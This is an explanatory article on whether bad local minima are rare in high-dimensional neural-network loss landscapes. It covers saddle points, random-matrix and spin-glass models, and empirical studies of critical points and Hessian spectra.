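# Are bad minima rare in high dimensions? Loss landscapes and the training of large neural networks

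## What is a bad minimum, and why was training expected to get stuck in one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. These are a weight on each connection between simple units and, usually, a bias for each unit. Training means choosing the parameters so that the network's outputs match a set of examples. The training loss is a single number that measures the mismatch, and it is zero when the outputs match exactly. Every setting of the parameters has a loss, so researchers picture the loss as the height of a surface, called the loss landscape, over the space of all possible settings. The landscape has as many dimensions as the network has parameters, which for large networks means millions or billions.

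Training moves downhill on this surface, so it can get stuck in a local minimum far above the lowest point. Large networks seldom do. A popular explanation is that the number of dimensions makes bad minima so few, or the regions leading to them so small, that training almost never reaches one. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what "bad" and "rare" mean, and writers use both words in more than one way.

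### Going downhill

The standard method goes back to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Their loss is half the squared difference between actual and desired outputs, summed over examples c and output units j:

E = ½ Σ_c Σ_j (y_jc − d_jc)²

Here y is the output the network gives and d the output it should give. Backpropagation is an efficient way to compute the gradient, meaning the slope of E with respect to every weight at once. Gradient descent then moves each weight a little against its slope,

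Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

and repeats. The number ε is the learning rate, or step size. Rumelhart and colleagues added up the gradient over all the examples before each move. Modern training mostly uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so each step points only roughly downhill. The noise can help. Dive into Deep Learning's *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a textbook chapter, lists among the benefits of SGD that the variation between batches can knock the parameters out of a local minimum.

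Gradient descent stops moving where the gradient is zero. Such a place is a critical point, and its type depends on how the surface curves around it. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, records the curvature, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Take two surfaces over the plane:

- x² + y² has zero gradient at the origin and Hessian eigenvalues 2 and 2. The surface curves upward every way, so the origin is a minimum.
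- x² − y² also has zero gradient at the origin, but its eigenvalues are 2 and −2. The loss rises along x and falls along y, so the origin is a saddle point.

The index of a critical point is the fraction of its eigenvalues that are negative: 0 for the first surface, ½ for the second.

Saddles delay gradient descent more than they trap it. With a step size of 0.1, each step on x² − y² multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. A run that starts at x = 1, y = 0.001 at first heads almost straight for the saddle at the origin. But after 38 steps, y has grown past 1 and x has shrunk to about 0.0002. Only a run that starts with y exactly zero ends at the saddle.

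The eigenvalue test is inconclusive when some eigenvalues are zero, which is normal in large networks. The smallest example has two weights in a chain, a and b, whose product should equal 1, so the loss is (ab − 1)². The loss is zero along the whole curve ab = 1. At the point (1, 1) the eigenvalues are 4 and 0, because the surface is steep across the curve and flat along it. The origin, where the loss is 1, is a saddle with eigenvalues 2 and −2. Cooper (2018), in *The Loss Landscape of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved a general version for smooth networks with a single output. If such a network has more parameters (n) than training examples (d), the settings with zero loss, if any exist, generically form a surface of n − d dimensions. At each of them the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zeros. The lowest places are therefore long connected valleys, and the usual picture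 of a bowl with a single lowest point is misleading.

For this reason, the standard definition of a local minimum allows nearby settings to have the same loss. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, require only that no nearby setting has a lower loss. A global minimum is a setting with the lowest attainable loss.

### Bad on the training data, or bad on new data

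A bad local minimum is a local minimum whose training loss is clearly above the lowest attainable. If a run ends there, the algorithm has failed at its task of fitting the examples.

A bad global minimum is a different kind of failure. The downhill search succeeds completely and the network fits the training data perfectly, but it performs poorly on a test set, which is data not used in training. In *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning*, E, Ma and colleagues (2020) call these "bad global minima" and treat why training avoids them as a central open question.

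A way out of every bad minimum would explain how a network reaches zero training loss, but not which of the many zero-loss settings it reaches or how well that setting performs on new data. Popular accounts often conflate these questions, arguing that high dimension provides such a way out and concluding that this is why large networks work so well.

"Overparameterised" also has two uses. Usually it means that a network has more parameters than it needs to fit the training data. Cooper, like E and colleagues, uses it for networks with more parameters than training examples. In teacher-student studies, where one network (the student) learns to copy another of known size (the teacher), it means that the student has more hidden units, the units between input and output, than the teacher. A student with six hidden units is overparameterised in this sense if its teacher has five, even if the student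 has only a few dozen parameters and trains on a million examples. A theorem about one kind of overparameterised network may not apply to the other.

### The fear of local minima

Rumelhart and colleagues called local minima the "most obvious drawback" of their method, though they had found that networks very rarely got stuck in ones much worse than the global minimum. They had seen this happen only in networks with just enough connections for the task. They wrote that adding a few more connections creates extra dimensions, which "provide paths around the barriers" that block the smaller network. This was already the dimensional explanation in 1986, based on three researchers' experience with small problems.

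Others had reason to doubt that training would succeed. No proof guaranteed that the method would converge, and in 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training even a three-node network is NP-complete, so (unless P = NP) no efficient algorithm can succeed on every data set. Sontag and Sussmann later constructed 125 training examples, in *Backpropagation Can Give Rise to Spurious Local Minima*, that produce a non-global local minimum in a network with no hidden units, only four weights and a threshold. Gori and Tesi (1992), in *On the problem of local minima in backpropagation*, proved convergence when the classes are linearly separable (a flat boundary can divide them), but noted that without this condition the method can get stuck even on simple examples.

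Some theory was also encouraging. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik showed in 1989 that in a network with one linear hidden layer, every critical point that isn't a global minimum is a saddle, as in the (ab − 1)² example. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (2016) traces the later argument that nearly all high-loss critical points in large random landscapes are saddles back to that result. But linear networks can compute only linear functions, and the worry persisted for useful, nonlinear networks. Fukumizu and Amari (1999), in *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons*, called local minima and plateaus "a serious problem". They proved that every critical point of a network with one fewer hidden unit reappears in the larger network as many critical points along lines. Adding a unit therefore doesn't remove the old critical points, although it may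 turn a minimum into a saddle.

At least one lecturer taught the dimensional explanation without much confidence. Old lecture notes from the University of Auckland include the question "do I believe this???" after the argument that more weights might mean more ways to escape a minimum, since a minimum with respect to one weight need not be a minimum with respect to the others.

By the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation. It is doubtful how much local minima were to blame. In a lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Geoffrey Hinton blamed computers that were thousands of times too slow, labelled data sets that were hundreds of times too small, and starting weights so small that the gradients died out on their way through the layers. He did not mention local minima. Hinton also showed the record of a 1995 bet, in which Larry Jackel of Bell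 Labs wagered that by 2000 there would be a theory of why big networks work on large data sets, and Vladimir Vapnik wagered that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. Both men lost their wagers.

### Networks that can memorise anything

The puzzle about new data became harder once large networks began to work. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training, and replaced every training label with a random one. Nothing connects a picture to a random label, so a network can fit the data only by memorising it. The researchers expected training to fail or slow down badly. With the learning settings unchanged, the network still fit the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true ones.

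| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

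All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, compared with 10% for guessing. On ImageNet, which has about a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

The networks' capacity to fit the labels is unsurprising. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 parameters, and the networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

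Bad global minima therefore exist for real data too. These networks can fit 25,000 correctly labelled photographs together with 25,000 wrongly labelled ones. A network that does so fits the first 25,000 perfectly but misclassifies 25,000 other photographs of the same kind. Yet ordinary training on the true labels gave the small Inception network 85.75% accuracy on the test set. The runs in the table used neither data augmentation nor weight decay, two common techniques against overfitting, so those techniques cannot explain why it avoided the bad solutions. The two plainer networks also fitted every true label but got about half of the test images wrong, which suggests that minima can be bad to different degrees and that the architecture affects how bad they are.

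*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that the gap between theory and practice predates this experiment, and found no satisfactory explanation after five years of effort. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, still call it a central puzzle. They trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, but on unseen images they grew more confident and increasingly disagreed with each other. With random labels, then, the starting weights determine which of the many perfect fits training finds. Twenty networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set, so different starting weights lead to much the same behaviour when the labels are real.

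Some property of training must favour the good fits. E and colleagues look for it in the training dynamics, and the effect is called implicit bias or implicit regularisation. A rival idea, the volume hypothesis, is that good fits take up far more of parameter space than bad ones.

### Rare in number, in volume, or in practice

The argument about saddles and the volume hypothesis both imply that bad minima are "rare", but in different senses. A toy landscape with one parameter, ranging from 0 to 1, shows the difference. The first 1% of the range is filled with 999 narrow pits, each with a high loss at the bottom. The other 99% is one wide valley with a low loss at the bottom.

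Bad minima make up 999 of the 1,000 minima but together cover only 1% of the line, so they are common by count and rare by volume, which on a line means length. Real parameter spaces have no edges, so measuring volume in them requires a weighting. A common choice is the probability distribution from which the starting weights are drawn.

Neither percentage determines how often training ends in a pit, because that also depends on where runs start and how large their steps are. With tiny steps, 1% of runs end in a pit if starting points are spread evenly along the line, and all of them do if the starting procedure always picks a point in the left-hand hundredth. Larger steps can reduce the share to practically none on the same landscape. Each pit is about 0.00001 wide. If its walls have a slope of about 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, a single step covers about 0.1, or ten thousand pit-widths.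 A run with steps that long cannot settle in a pit, so if it comes to rest anywhere, it will be in the wide valley.

In *Scenes from Exclusive-Or*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) observed this kind of dependence in a real network with only nine parameters, which had to learn exclusive-or (answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1). They varied the learning rate, the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and the range of the random starting weights, and counted the runs that had not learned the function after 50,000 passes through its four examples. Few runs failed with starting ranges up to about 0.5, but with ranges between 2 and 4 the failure rate varied from 5 to 50 percent. Some failed runs may have been crossing a plateau rather than sitting in a local minimum, so the failure rate does not measure how often training got stuck in one. The results still cast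 doubt on the reassurance of 1986, which Kolen and Pollack attributed to Rumelhart and colleagues always starting from a small, calm region around zero.

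## Why would more dimensions make bad local minima rare?

The dimensional explanation in 1986 was that extra connections open paths around a barrier. Later writers calculated how likely a critical point is to be a minimum, and found that the probability shrinks very quickly as the number of dimensions grows. The crudest version of this calculation takes one line. Physicists and mathematicians have worked out better versions for random landscapes, and these lead to a rather different conclusion.

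### Coin flips

The Hessian at a critical point in D dimensions has D eigenvalues. Leaving aside eigenvalues of exactly zero, the point is a minimum only if all D are positive. Suppose each is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. Then the critical point is a minimum with probability 2^−D. For D = 10 that is 1 in 1,024, and for D = 100 it is about 8 × 10^−31.

*ldl 2 nonconvex optimization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, does the calculation for a network with 10,000 parameters. It estimates that training would pass about 10^3000 critical points, on average, before reaching a minimum, and concludes that getting stuck "isn't really a problem for deep learning". Its author warned that the calculation requires the curvatures to be independent, which they usually aren't in networks, and called it "a stupid computation" in the comments.

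Even if the curvatures were independent, the factor 2^−D would not depend on the loss, so it would apply equally to good minima, bad minima, and the global minimum. The coin-flip argument therefore gives no reason to think that the minima training does find will be good. Showing that would require a link between the loss at a critical point and the curvature there.

### Eigenvalues that repel each other

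The eigenvalues of a Hessian are also not separate coins, because they all come from one symmetric matrix. Take a 2 × 2 matrix with a and c on the diagonal and b in the other two places. The gap between its eigenvalues is

√((a − c)² + 4b²)

which is zero only if a = c and b = 0 at the same time. If the entries are random, two coincidences are much less likely than one, so the eigenvalues seldom lie close together. Mathematicians say that they repel each other.

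The standard model is a large symmetric matrix whose entries are independent normal random numbers, apart from the symmetry. Dean and Majumdar (2006), in *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, treated its eigenvalues as electric charges on a line. A spring-like force pulls each charge towards zero, and every pair of charges pushes apart. Left alone, the charges spread out into a semicircular distribution between −√(2D) and √(2D), with half of them on each side of zero. To make all the eigenvalues positive, one has to squeeze every charge into the positive half. There are about D²/2 pairs, so the cost of squeezing grows with D², and for large D the probability falls roughly as

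exp(−(ln 3 / 4) D²)

where (ln 3)/4 is about 0.2747. The same expression can be written as 3^(−D²/4). At D = 10 it gives 3^−25, or about 1.2 × 10^−12, compared with about 10^−3 for ten coin flips.

The formula is only the leading term, and the corrections are large at small sizes. *On the probability that all eigenvalues of Gaussian, Wishart, and double Wishart…* (Chiani, 2015) shows how to compute the probability exactly. The table compares Chiani's values with the other two estimates.

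| D | Coin flips, 2^−D | Leading formula | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 1.0 × 10^−3 | 1.4 × 10^−4 |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10^−4 | 1.2 × 10^−12 | 2.3 × 10^−14 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10^−16 | 6.3 × 10^−299 | 2.4 × 10^−307 |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10^−31 | 1.6 × 10^−1193 | 2.7 × 10^−1210 |

At D = 10 the coin-flip estimate is already too large by a factor of about 40 billion. It can never be too small for these matrices, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues if all D of its diagonal entries are positive, and the probability of that alone is 2^−D.

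Number theorists encountered the same probability when they asked how often a random quadratic equation has a solution in whole numbers. In *What is the probability that a random integral quadratic form in n…*, Bhargava, Cremona and colleagues (2015) computed the chance that the eigenvalues have mixed signs, which at a critical point means a saddle. It is 70.7% in two dimensions, 95.0% in three and 99.97% in five. In eight dimensions, only about one matrix in a billion gives a minimum, and about one in a billion gives a maximum. The chance of mixed signs also rises when the coefficients are drawn uniformly from an interval instead of from a normal distribution, from 62.7% in two dimensions to 99.8% in five.

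Repulsion also makes the number of positive eigenvalues very predictable. If 10,000 independent points each fall in an interval with probability one half, the number inside has a variance of 2,500. *How many eigenvalues of a Gaussian random matrix are positive?* (2010) shows that for the eigenvalues of a random matrix, the variance grows only with the logarithm of the expected number inside. The logarithmic term is about 1.7 for an interval expected to hold 5,000 eigenvalues. Almost every such matrix therefore has very close to the typical mix of positive and negative eigenvalues.

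### Height and curvature in a random landscape

The argument so far concerns only matrices. In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces*, Bray and Dean (2006) studied a landscape called a Gaussian random field, a random surface whose heights follow a joint normal distribution, with similar heights at nearby points. They calculated the average number of critical points at each height and index.

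In such a landscape, height and curvature are linked. An unusually low point tends to have higher ground all around it, so the surface there tends to curve upward in every direction. In Bray and Dean's equations, a low height adds roughly the same positive amount to every eigenvalue. The whole semicircle of eigenvalues therefore shifts in the positive direction, and no eigenvalue has to move closer to its neighbours.

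This greatly affects the probability of a minimum, because squeezing D charges into half the line takes energy that grows as D², while sliding them all together takes energy that grows only as D. Bray and Dean's formulas imply that roughly a fraction e^−D of all critical points are minima. At D = 10 that is about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 1,024 for coin flips and 1 in 44 trillion for a bare random matrix. So even in a purely random landscape, the exp(−cD²) law underestimates the share of minima, which is much closer to the coin-flip estimate.

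The link between height and curvature also means that the index rises with height, which the coin-flip argument didn't show. Bray and Dean mention a version, common in simulations, in which the correlation between the heights of two points falls with distance along a bell curve. Their equations give an index of one half for critical points at the average height. Below a certain threshold, nearly all critical points are minima. Halfway from the average height down to that threshold, the typical index is about 0.20, and three quarters of the way down it is about 0.07. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical critical point halfway down still has almost 200 directions in which the surface curves downward.

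The serious form of the dimensional argument is that critical points at high loss are nearly all saddles, with many directions in which the loss decreases, and that minima occur mostly at low loss.

Minima can be a tiny fraction of the critical points and still be numerous. The following numbers are for the same version in 100 dimensions, with distance measured so that the heights of two points one unit apart in every coordinate have a correlation of 0.61. The fraction of critical points that are minima is e^−100 in a box of any size. A box with sides of length 10 contains about 10^−5 minima on average, so it almost certainly contains none. A box with sides of length 20 contains roughly 10^25 on average, because it has about 10^68 critical points.

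Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, proved a general result of this kind about the average number of critical points with a given number of downhill directions (zero for a minimum). They found three regimes, depending on how fast the volume of the region grows with the dimension. In the first, the average number falls exponentially as the dimension grows. In the second, the average number of these points below a given level grows exponentially if that level is above a critical value and shrinks exponentially if it is below. The rate is the same for minima as for saddles with one or two downhill directions. The third regime has a layered structure, which mathematicians had already found in spin glasses.

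The size of the box also affects how far a typical minimum is above the lowest one. In Bray and Dean's formulas, the height of most minima depends on the correlations, not on the size of the box. But the lowest minimum gets lower as the box grows, because a larger box has more chances to contain an exceptionally deep point. In a large enough box, most minima are therefore well above the global minimum, even in high dimensions.

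### Spin glasses

In the landscape that machine-learning researchers borrowed from physics, the minima do cluster near the lowest energy. The landscape comes from the spherical p-spin model, a simplified mathematical model of a spin glass, which is a magnet whose atoms align irregularly. A state of the model is a list of D numbers whose squares average 1, so the possible states form a sphere. The energy of a state is the sum of all products of p of these numbers, each multiplied by a random coefficient.

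The case p = 2 is easy to solve and illustrates the whole argument. The energy is then a quadratic function defined by a random symmetric matrix. It has 2D critical points, two along each of the matrix's D eigenvectors, and their heights are the eigenvalues. The lowest pair has no downhill directions, and each higher pair has one more than the pair below it. The only minima are therefore the two lowest points, and both are global.

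For p = 3 or more the landscape is much rougher. Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, proved that the low-lying critical points nevertheless keep to a strict order. Two energies, both measured per dimension, bound the region where minima occur. The lower one, −E₀, is a floor: critical points below it are exponentially unlikely. The upper one is −E∞, where

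E∞ = 2√((p − 1)/p)

For p = 3, the floor is at about −1.657 and the upper bound is at about −1.633. The chance of finding any minimum above the upper bound falls like exp(−cD²), so a D² law does hold here. When D is large, every minimum therefore almost certainly lies within about 1.5% of the floor, and a search that ends in any of them does nearly as well as possible. In Auffinger and colleagues' formulas, the band between the floor and the upper bound widens as p grows, to about 3.5% of the floor's depth for p = 4 and about 11% for p = 10.

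Inside the band, the critical points form layers. For p = 3, all critical points between −1.657 and about −1.653 are minima. The next layer also contains saddles with one downhill direction, the one above it adds saddles with two, and the layers get thinner towards the top of the band. Above the band, the number of downhill directions at every critical point grows without limit as D increases.

There are still a great many minima. For p = 3, the average number of critical points grows like 2^(D/2), and a fraction of about e^(−D/3) of them are minima. With D = 10,000, that fraction is about 10^−1448, but there are about 10^1505 critical points, so some 10^57 minima remain. High barriers also separate these minima, and the climb from the deepest point to any other minimum grows in proportion to D.

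### From a ReLU network to a spin glass

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues, 2015) argued that the loss of a large network resembles the energy of a spin glass. It considered networks of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. Signals travel through such a network along paths, each of which starts at one input, passes through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. If every unit on a path receives a positive input, the path contributes the value of its starting input times all the weights along the way. Otherwise it contributes nothing. The network's output is the sum of these contributions. With H layers of weights, each term in the sum contains a product of H weights, just as each term in the energy of a p-spin glass contains a product of p numbers.

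To turn this resemblance into an identity, Choromanska and colleagues had to assume several things:

- Each path has its own input value, drawn independently from a normal distribution. In a real network, all the paths that start from one pixel carry the same value.
- Each path is on with the same probability, independently of the inputs. In a real network the inputs and weights determine which units are on, and a unit that switches off shuts down every path through it.
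- Most weights are redundant, so a much smaller set of distinct weights can stand in for them. The evidence was earlier work in which up to 95% of a network's parameters could be predicted from the rest or left untrained.
- The distinct weights are spread so evenly through the network that every ordered product of H of them occurs about equally often.
- The average squared weight stays constant, which puts the weights on a sphere.

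For one of the two loss functions they treated, Choromanska and colleagues also replaced the loss's cutoff at zero with another independent random switch. After these steps the loss is, up to constants, the energy of a spherical spin glass with p = H, so Auffinger and colleagues' theorems apply to it directly. Choromanska and colleagues described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic", and they conjectured, but did not prove, that SGD ends up in the band of good minima.

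The first two assumptions remove most of the structure that defines a neural network. The labels also disappear from the final formula, because the random inputs are symmetric around zero and changing their sign makes no statistical difference. The landscape is therefore statistically the same whether the labels are true or random. Such a model may describe how hard it is to reduce the training loss, but it cannot explain why a network trained on real labels does well on new data.

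The spin glass also has a different number of dimensions from the network. It has Λ dimensions, where Λ is the H-th root of the number of paths. A network with 100 inputs, one hidden layer of 500 units and a single output has 50,500 weights and 50,000 paths, so Λ is the square root of 50,000, or about 224. Even if every assumption held, the dimension to use in the theorems would be Λ, not the number of parameters.

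Choromanska and colleagues compared the two systems experimentally. They ran SGD from 1,000 random starting points on spin glasses with between 25 and 500 dimensions. They also trained 1,000 networks at each of five sizes, from 25 to 500 hidden units, to classify handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Many runs on the small spin glasses ended in poor minima, while the final energies on the larger ones clustered around the threshold −E∞. Similarly, the networks' final losses, after rescaling, varied less from run to run as the networks grew.

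They checked that the runs had not stopped at high saddles. For networks with up to 100 hidden units, they computed the Hessian at the end of each run and counted eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in magnitude as zero. Every solution was either a minimum or a saddle with an index of around 0.01. Simulated annealing, a search method that uses no gradients and so has no special tendency to stall at saddles, did no better than SGD.

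These results fit the theory less closely than they seem to, because the histograms show the loss on test data and the theory concerns the training loss. Across runs, the correlation between the two losses fell from 0.76 with 25 hidden units to 0.41 with 500. Choromanska and colleagues took this as a sign that searching for the global minimum does little to improve performance on new data. But the correlation may have fallen partly because the training losses became almost equal across runs, which left little variation to correlate with the test loss.

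The experiments also used networks with only one hidden layer. Such a network has two layers of weights, so H = 2, and the matching spin glass has only 2Λ critical points and no bad minima. The layers of critical points and the band of exponentially many minima appear only when H is at least 3, so the experiments could not test the part of the theory the paper is known for.

### A rare kind of critical point can still be where training ends

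How well the argument applies to a landscape depends first on how its curvatures are related. In the bowl x₁² + x₂² + … + x_D², the only critical point is a minimum, however large D is. The coin-flip formula gives a probability of 2^−D that this point is a minimum, but the correct probability is 1. Many parameters may also move together, leaving few independent choices. A commenter on the LessWrong post described projects with nominally 10,000 parameters that "definitely had plenty of local minima". The parameters came in clusters that had to be small together or not at all, so the problem "wasn't 'really' 10,000-dimensional". The formula also doesn't account for zero eigenvalues, which are normal in large networks.

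Another commenter raised a more basic objection, which is that training uses an algorithm that moves toward minima rather than picking critical points at random. A ball released on hilly ground comes to rest in a hollow, however many mountain passes there are for each hollow. Since descent almost never ends at a saddle, the share of saddles among critical points is close to irrelevant. The height of the minima and the size of their basins of attraction matter instead.

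In Bray and Dean's formula, the index rises with energy differently than it does in simulations of glassy materials. They suggested that one possible reason is how the simulations sample critical points. Researchers usually let the system settle, freeze it and then search for critical points nearby, which may favour some kinds over others, while the formula weights every critical point equally.

A simple landscape shows how different the two questions can be. Its loss is a sum of 100 terms, one for each parameter. Each term has a good valley with a floor at 0, a bad valley with a floor at 1, and a hilltop between them at height 2. At a critical point of the whole landscape, each parameter is at one of these three places, so there are 3^100 critical points, or about 5 × 10^47. The minima are the 2^100 critical points with no parameter on a hilltop, which make up a fraction of about 2 × 10^−18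 of the total.

All of the dimensional argument so far holds here. The signs of the curvatures are independent across parameters. Minima are a vanishing share of critical points, and the index tends to rise with the loss. There are no minima above a loss of 100, which is half the highest loss at any critical point.

Gradient descent still gets stuck, because it moves each parameter separately into the nearer valley. If half of the starting points lead to each valley, about half of the parameters end up in the bad one. Nearly every run finishes with a loss between 35 and 65, and the chance of reaching the global minimum is 2^−100. More dimensions make this worse, since the typical final loss grows in proportion to D while the lowest attainable loss stays at zero.

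Nobody thinks a network's loss splits into separate terms like this, but the example affects how to interpret Choromanska and colleagues' histograms. As D grows, the final losses in the two-valley landscape also cluster more tightly relative to their average, because the number of parameters in bad valleys is a sum of many independent choices. Runs can therefore end at similar losses even when all of them are stuck well above the lowest attainable loss. Distinguishing this case from the spin-glass picture requires knowing the lowest attainable loss as well as the spread.

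In the spin glass model, gradient descent gets stuck in one of an enormous number of local minima, contrary to the popular story that it escapes every one through some extra dimension. Choromanska and colleagues wrote that it "gets trapped roughly at the barrier" at −E∞, at the top of the band, and that going on to the global minimum would take exponentially long. For p = 3 the result is still good, because all the minima happen to lie within about 1.5% of the lowest energy. For p = 10, which corresponds to a network with ten layers of weights, a run that stops at the top of the band is about 11% short of the lowest energy.

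## Do the landscapes of real networks look like random ones?

If a real network's landscape resembles a random one, critical points at high loss should have a high index, and the Hessian's eigenvalues should form a semicircle that shifts left as the loss rises. In *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) reported what they believed was the first test of either prediction on neural networks, and their results became famous.

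### Searching for critical points

Gradient descent drifts away from saddles, so Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method to find them. It fits a quadratic surface to the loss at the current point and jumps to the point where that surface is level. The step is −H⁻¹g, where g is the gradient and H the Hessian. On the surface x² − y², a single Newton step from any starting point lands on the saddle point at the origin.

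The method takes a lot of computation, so the networks had to be small. Dauphin and colleagues shrank the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 to 10 by 10 pixels. For MNIST they used a network with one hidden layer and ran 200 searches. Half started close to weights that earlier training runs had passed through, and half started from random weights. For CIFAR-10 they trained 100 three-layer networks for between 10 and 300 epochs (passes through the data) and started searches from points along the way.

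At the critical points that Dauphin and colleagues found, the index was close to zero when the error was low and rose steadily along a curve as the error increased, as in Bray and Dean's formulas. The eigenvalues also shifted to the left with increasing error, but their distribution had a tall peak at zero and was not a semicircle. They interpreted the peak as a sign of a plateau around every critical point.

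They also showed that training can stall without reaching a minimum. SGD on an autoencoder (a network that learns to reproduce its input) with seven hidden layers stopped improving at a mean squared error of 1.0. Continuing from that point, a modified Newton's method that moves away from saddles lowered the error to 0.57, below the previous record of 0.69.

### Searches that stop on a slope

The peak at zero makes the search for critical points unreliable, because Newton's method divides by the eigenvalues and many of them are close to zero. Charles Frye, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to extend the 2014 result to larger networks but could not reproduce it. He reports in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (2020) that the gradient at the supposed critical points did not shrink.

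*Numerically Recovering the Critical Points of a Deep Linear Autoencoder* (Frye, Wadia and colleagues, 2019) tested the method on a network whose critical points are known exactly. The network had 16 inputs, 4 linear hidden units and 16 outputs, so it could pass on at most four of the 16 independent directions in which the data vary. If weight settings that compute the same function are counted as one point, each critical point corresponds to a choice of four or fewer directions, which gives 2,517 critical points. Choosing the four directions with the greatest variance gives the only minimum, and the other 2,516 choices are saddles.

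The searches worked on this network, provided that the squared length of the gradient fell below 10⁻¹⁰. Looser cutoffs gave points with the wrong loss and index. Jeffrey Pennington and Yasaman Bahri, who did a similar study in 2017, had accepted anything below 10⁻⁶, and Dauphin and colleagues had not reported a cutoff. Frye and colleagues then plotted index against loss for ordinary points along the training path, without searching for critical points. They got the same upward-bending curve, so the curve is not evidence that the points on it are critical.

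On nonlinear networks the searches mostly failed. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020), in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses*, traced much of the failure to what they called gradient-flat points. At a gradient-flat point that isn't critical, the loss still slopes, but the Hessian has zero curvature in the direction of the slope. One of their examples, reduced to a single variable, is the function

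x⁴/4 − 3x² + 9x

whose slope is x³ − 6x + 9. The slope is zero only at x = −3. At x = √2 it is about 3.3, and it is larger on both sides. A search that tries to make the slope smaller gets stuck at √2, although gradient descent would go straight past. The search for critical points thus has bad local minima of its own.

Frye and colleagues ran 100 searches on an autoencoder for MNIST images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, with hidden layers of 8 and 16 units and about 550 parameters. Fourteen searches reached likely critical points, 28 ended in gradient-flat regions and the other 58 ended in neither. They then plotted index against loss for the points along the search paths that were most gradient-flat. The 2014 curve appeared again, though most of these points were not critical. The few that probably were critical did not follow the curve, because they had a low index but the same loss as a network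 with every parameter set to zero.

In another experiment, a network with 1,160 parameters was trained on random labels for 50 digits, and one search ended at a bad local minimum. The loss there was ln 2, the same as for a network that gives both classes even odds. This minimum is probably weak evidence about ordinary training. The network had no biases, and its loss included a penalty on large weights. Setting all the weights to zero gives a loss of exactly ln 2. Near that setting, the output barely changes because it depends on products of three small weights, while the penalty rises in every direction, which is enough to make the all-zero setting a local minimum.

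Frye concluded that the famous results "need an asterisk", which seems fair. Frye's networks were tiny, and without the missing cutoff nobody can be sure what kind of points Dauphin and colleagues found. An index that rises with the loss may still describe the regions that training passes through well. But the curve is weak evidence that there are no minima at high loss, because that claim is about critical points.

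### Flat in almost every direction

Researchers can avoid the search by measuring the Hessian wherever training stops. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) computed exact Hessians for small networks, including one with about 5,000 parameters. After training, nearly all the eigenvalues were in a bulk close to zero, with a few large positive ones far from it.

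A standard decomposition explains why. Write f for the network's output on one of N training examples and ℓ for the loss as a function of that output. The Hessian is then

H = (1/N) Σ ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + (1/N) Σ ℓ′ ∇²f

Each term in the first sum adds upward curvature in a single direction, so with N examples that sum has at most N non-zero eigenvalues. The second sum shrinks as the fit improves, because ℓ′ approaches zero. When the fit is good and there are many more parameters than examples, most eigenvalues must therefore be near zero, as in Cooper's theorem. Examples of the same class also tend to have similar gradients, so their terms reinforce each other, which should give roughly one large eigenvalue per class.

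Sagun and colleagues tested this on artificial data with between 2 and 50 classes. In ReLU networks, the number of large eigenvalues roughly matched the number of classes. When they trained networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units on the same 1,000 MNIST digits, the large eigenvalues hardly changed.

The standard random matrix, by contrast, has a semicircle that widens as D grows and no isolated eigenvalues, and only about 1.3% of its eigenvalues are closer to zero than a hundredth of the semicircle's radius. In the real networks, extra parameters mostly add directions in which the loss barely curves. Formulas such as 2^−D and exp(−cD²) treat every parameter as another chance for the surface to curve downward, so these measurements don't support using the number of parameters as D.

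The eigenvalues also suggest that training may not end in a minimum of any kind. Sagun and colleagues kept training long after the loss had stopped improving noticeably, and some eigenvalues were still negative, so strictly speaking these runs had not reached a local minimum. The negative eigenvalues were far smaller in magnitude than the large positive ones, and the share of eigenvalues that were negative stayed about the same as the networks grew.

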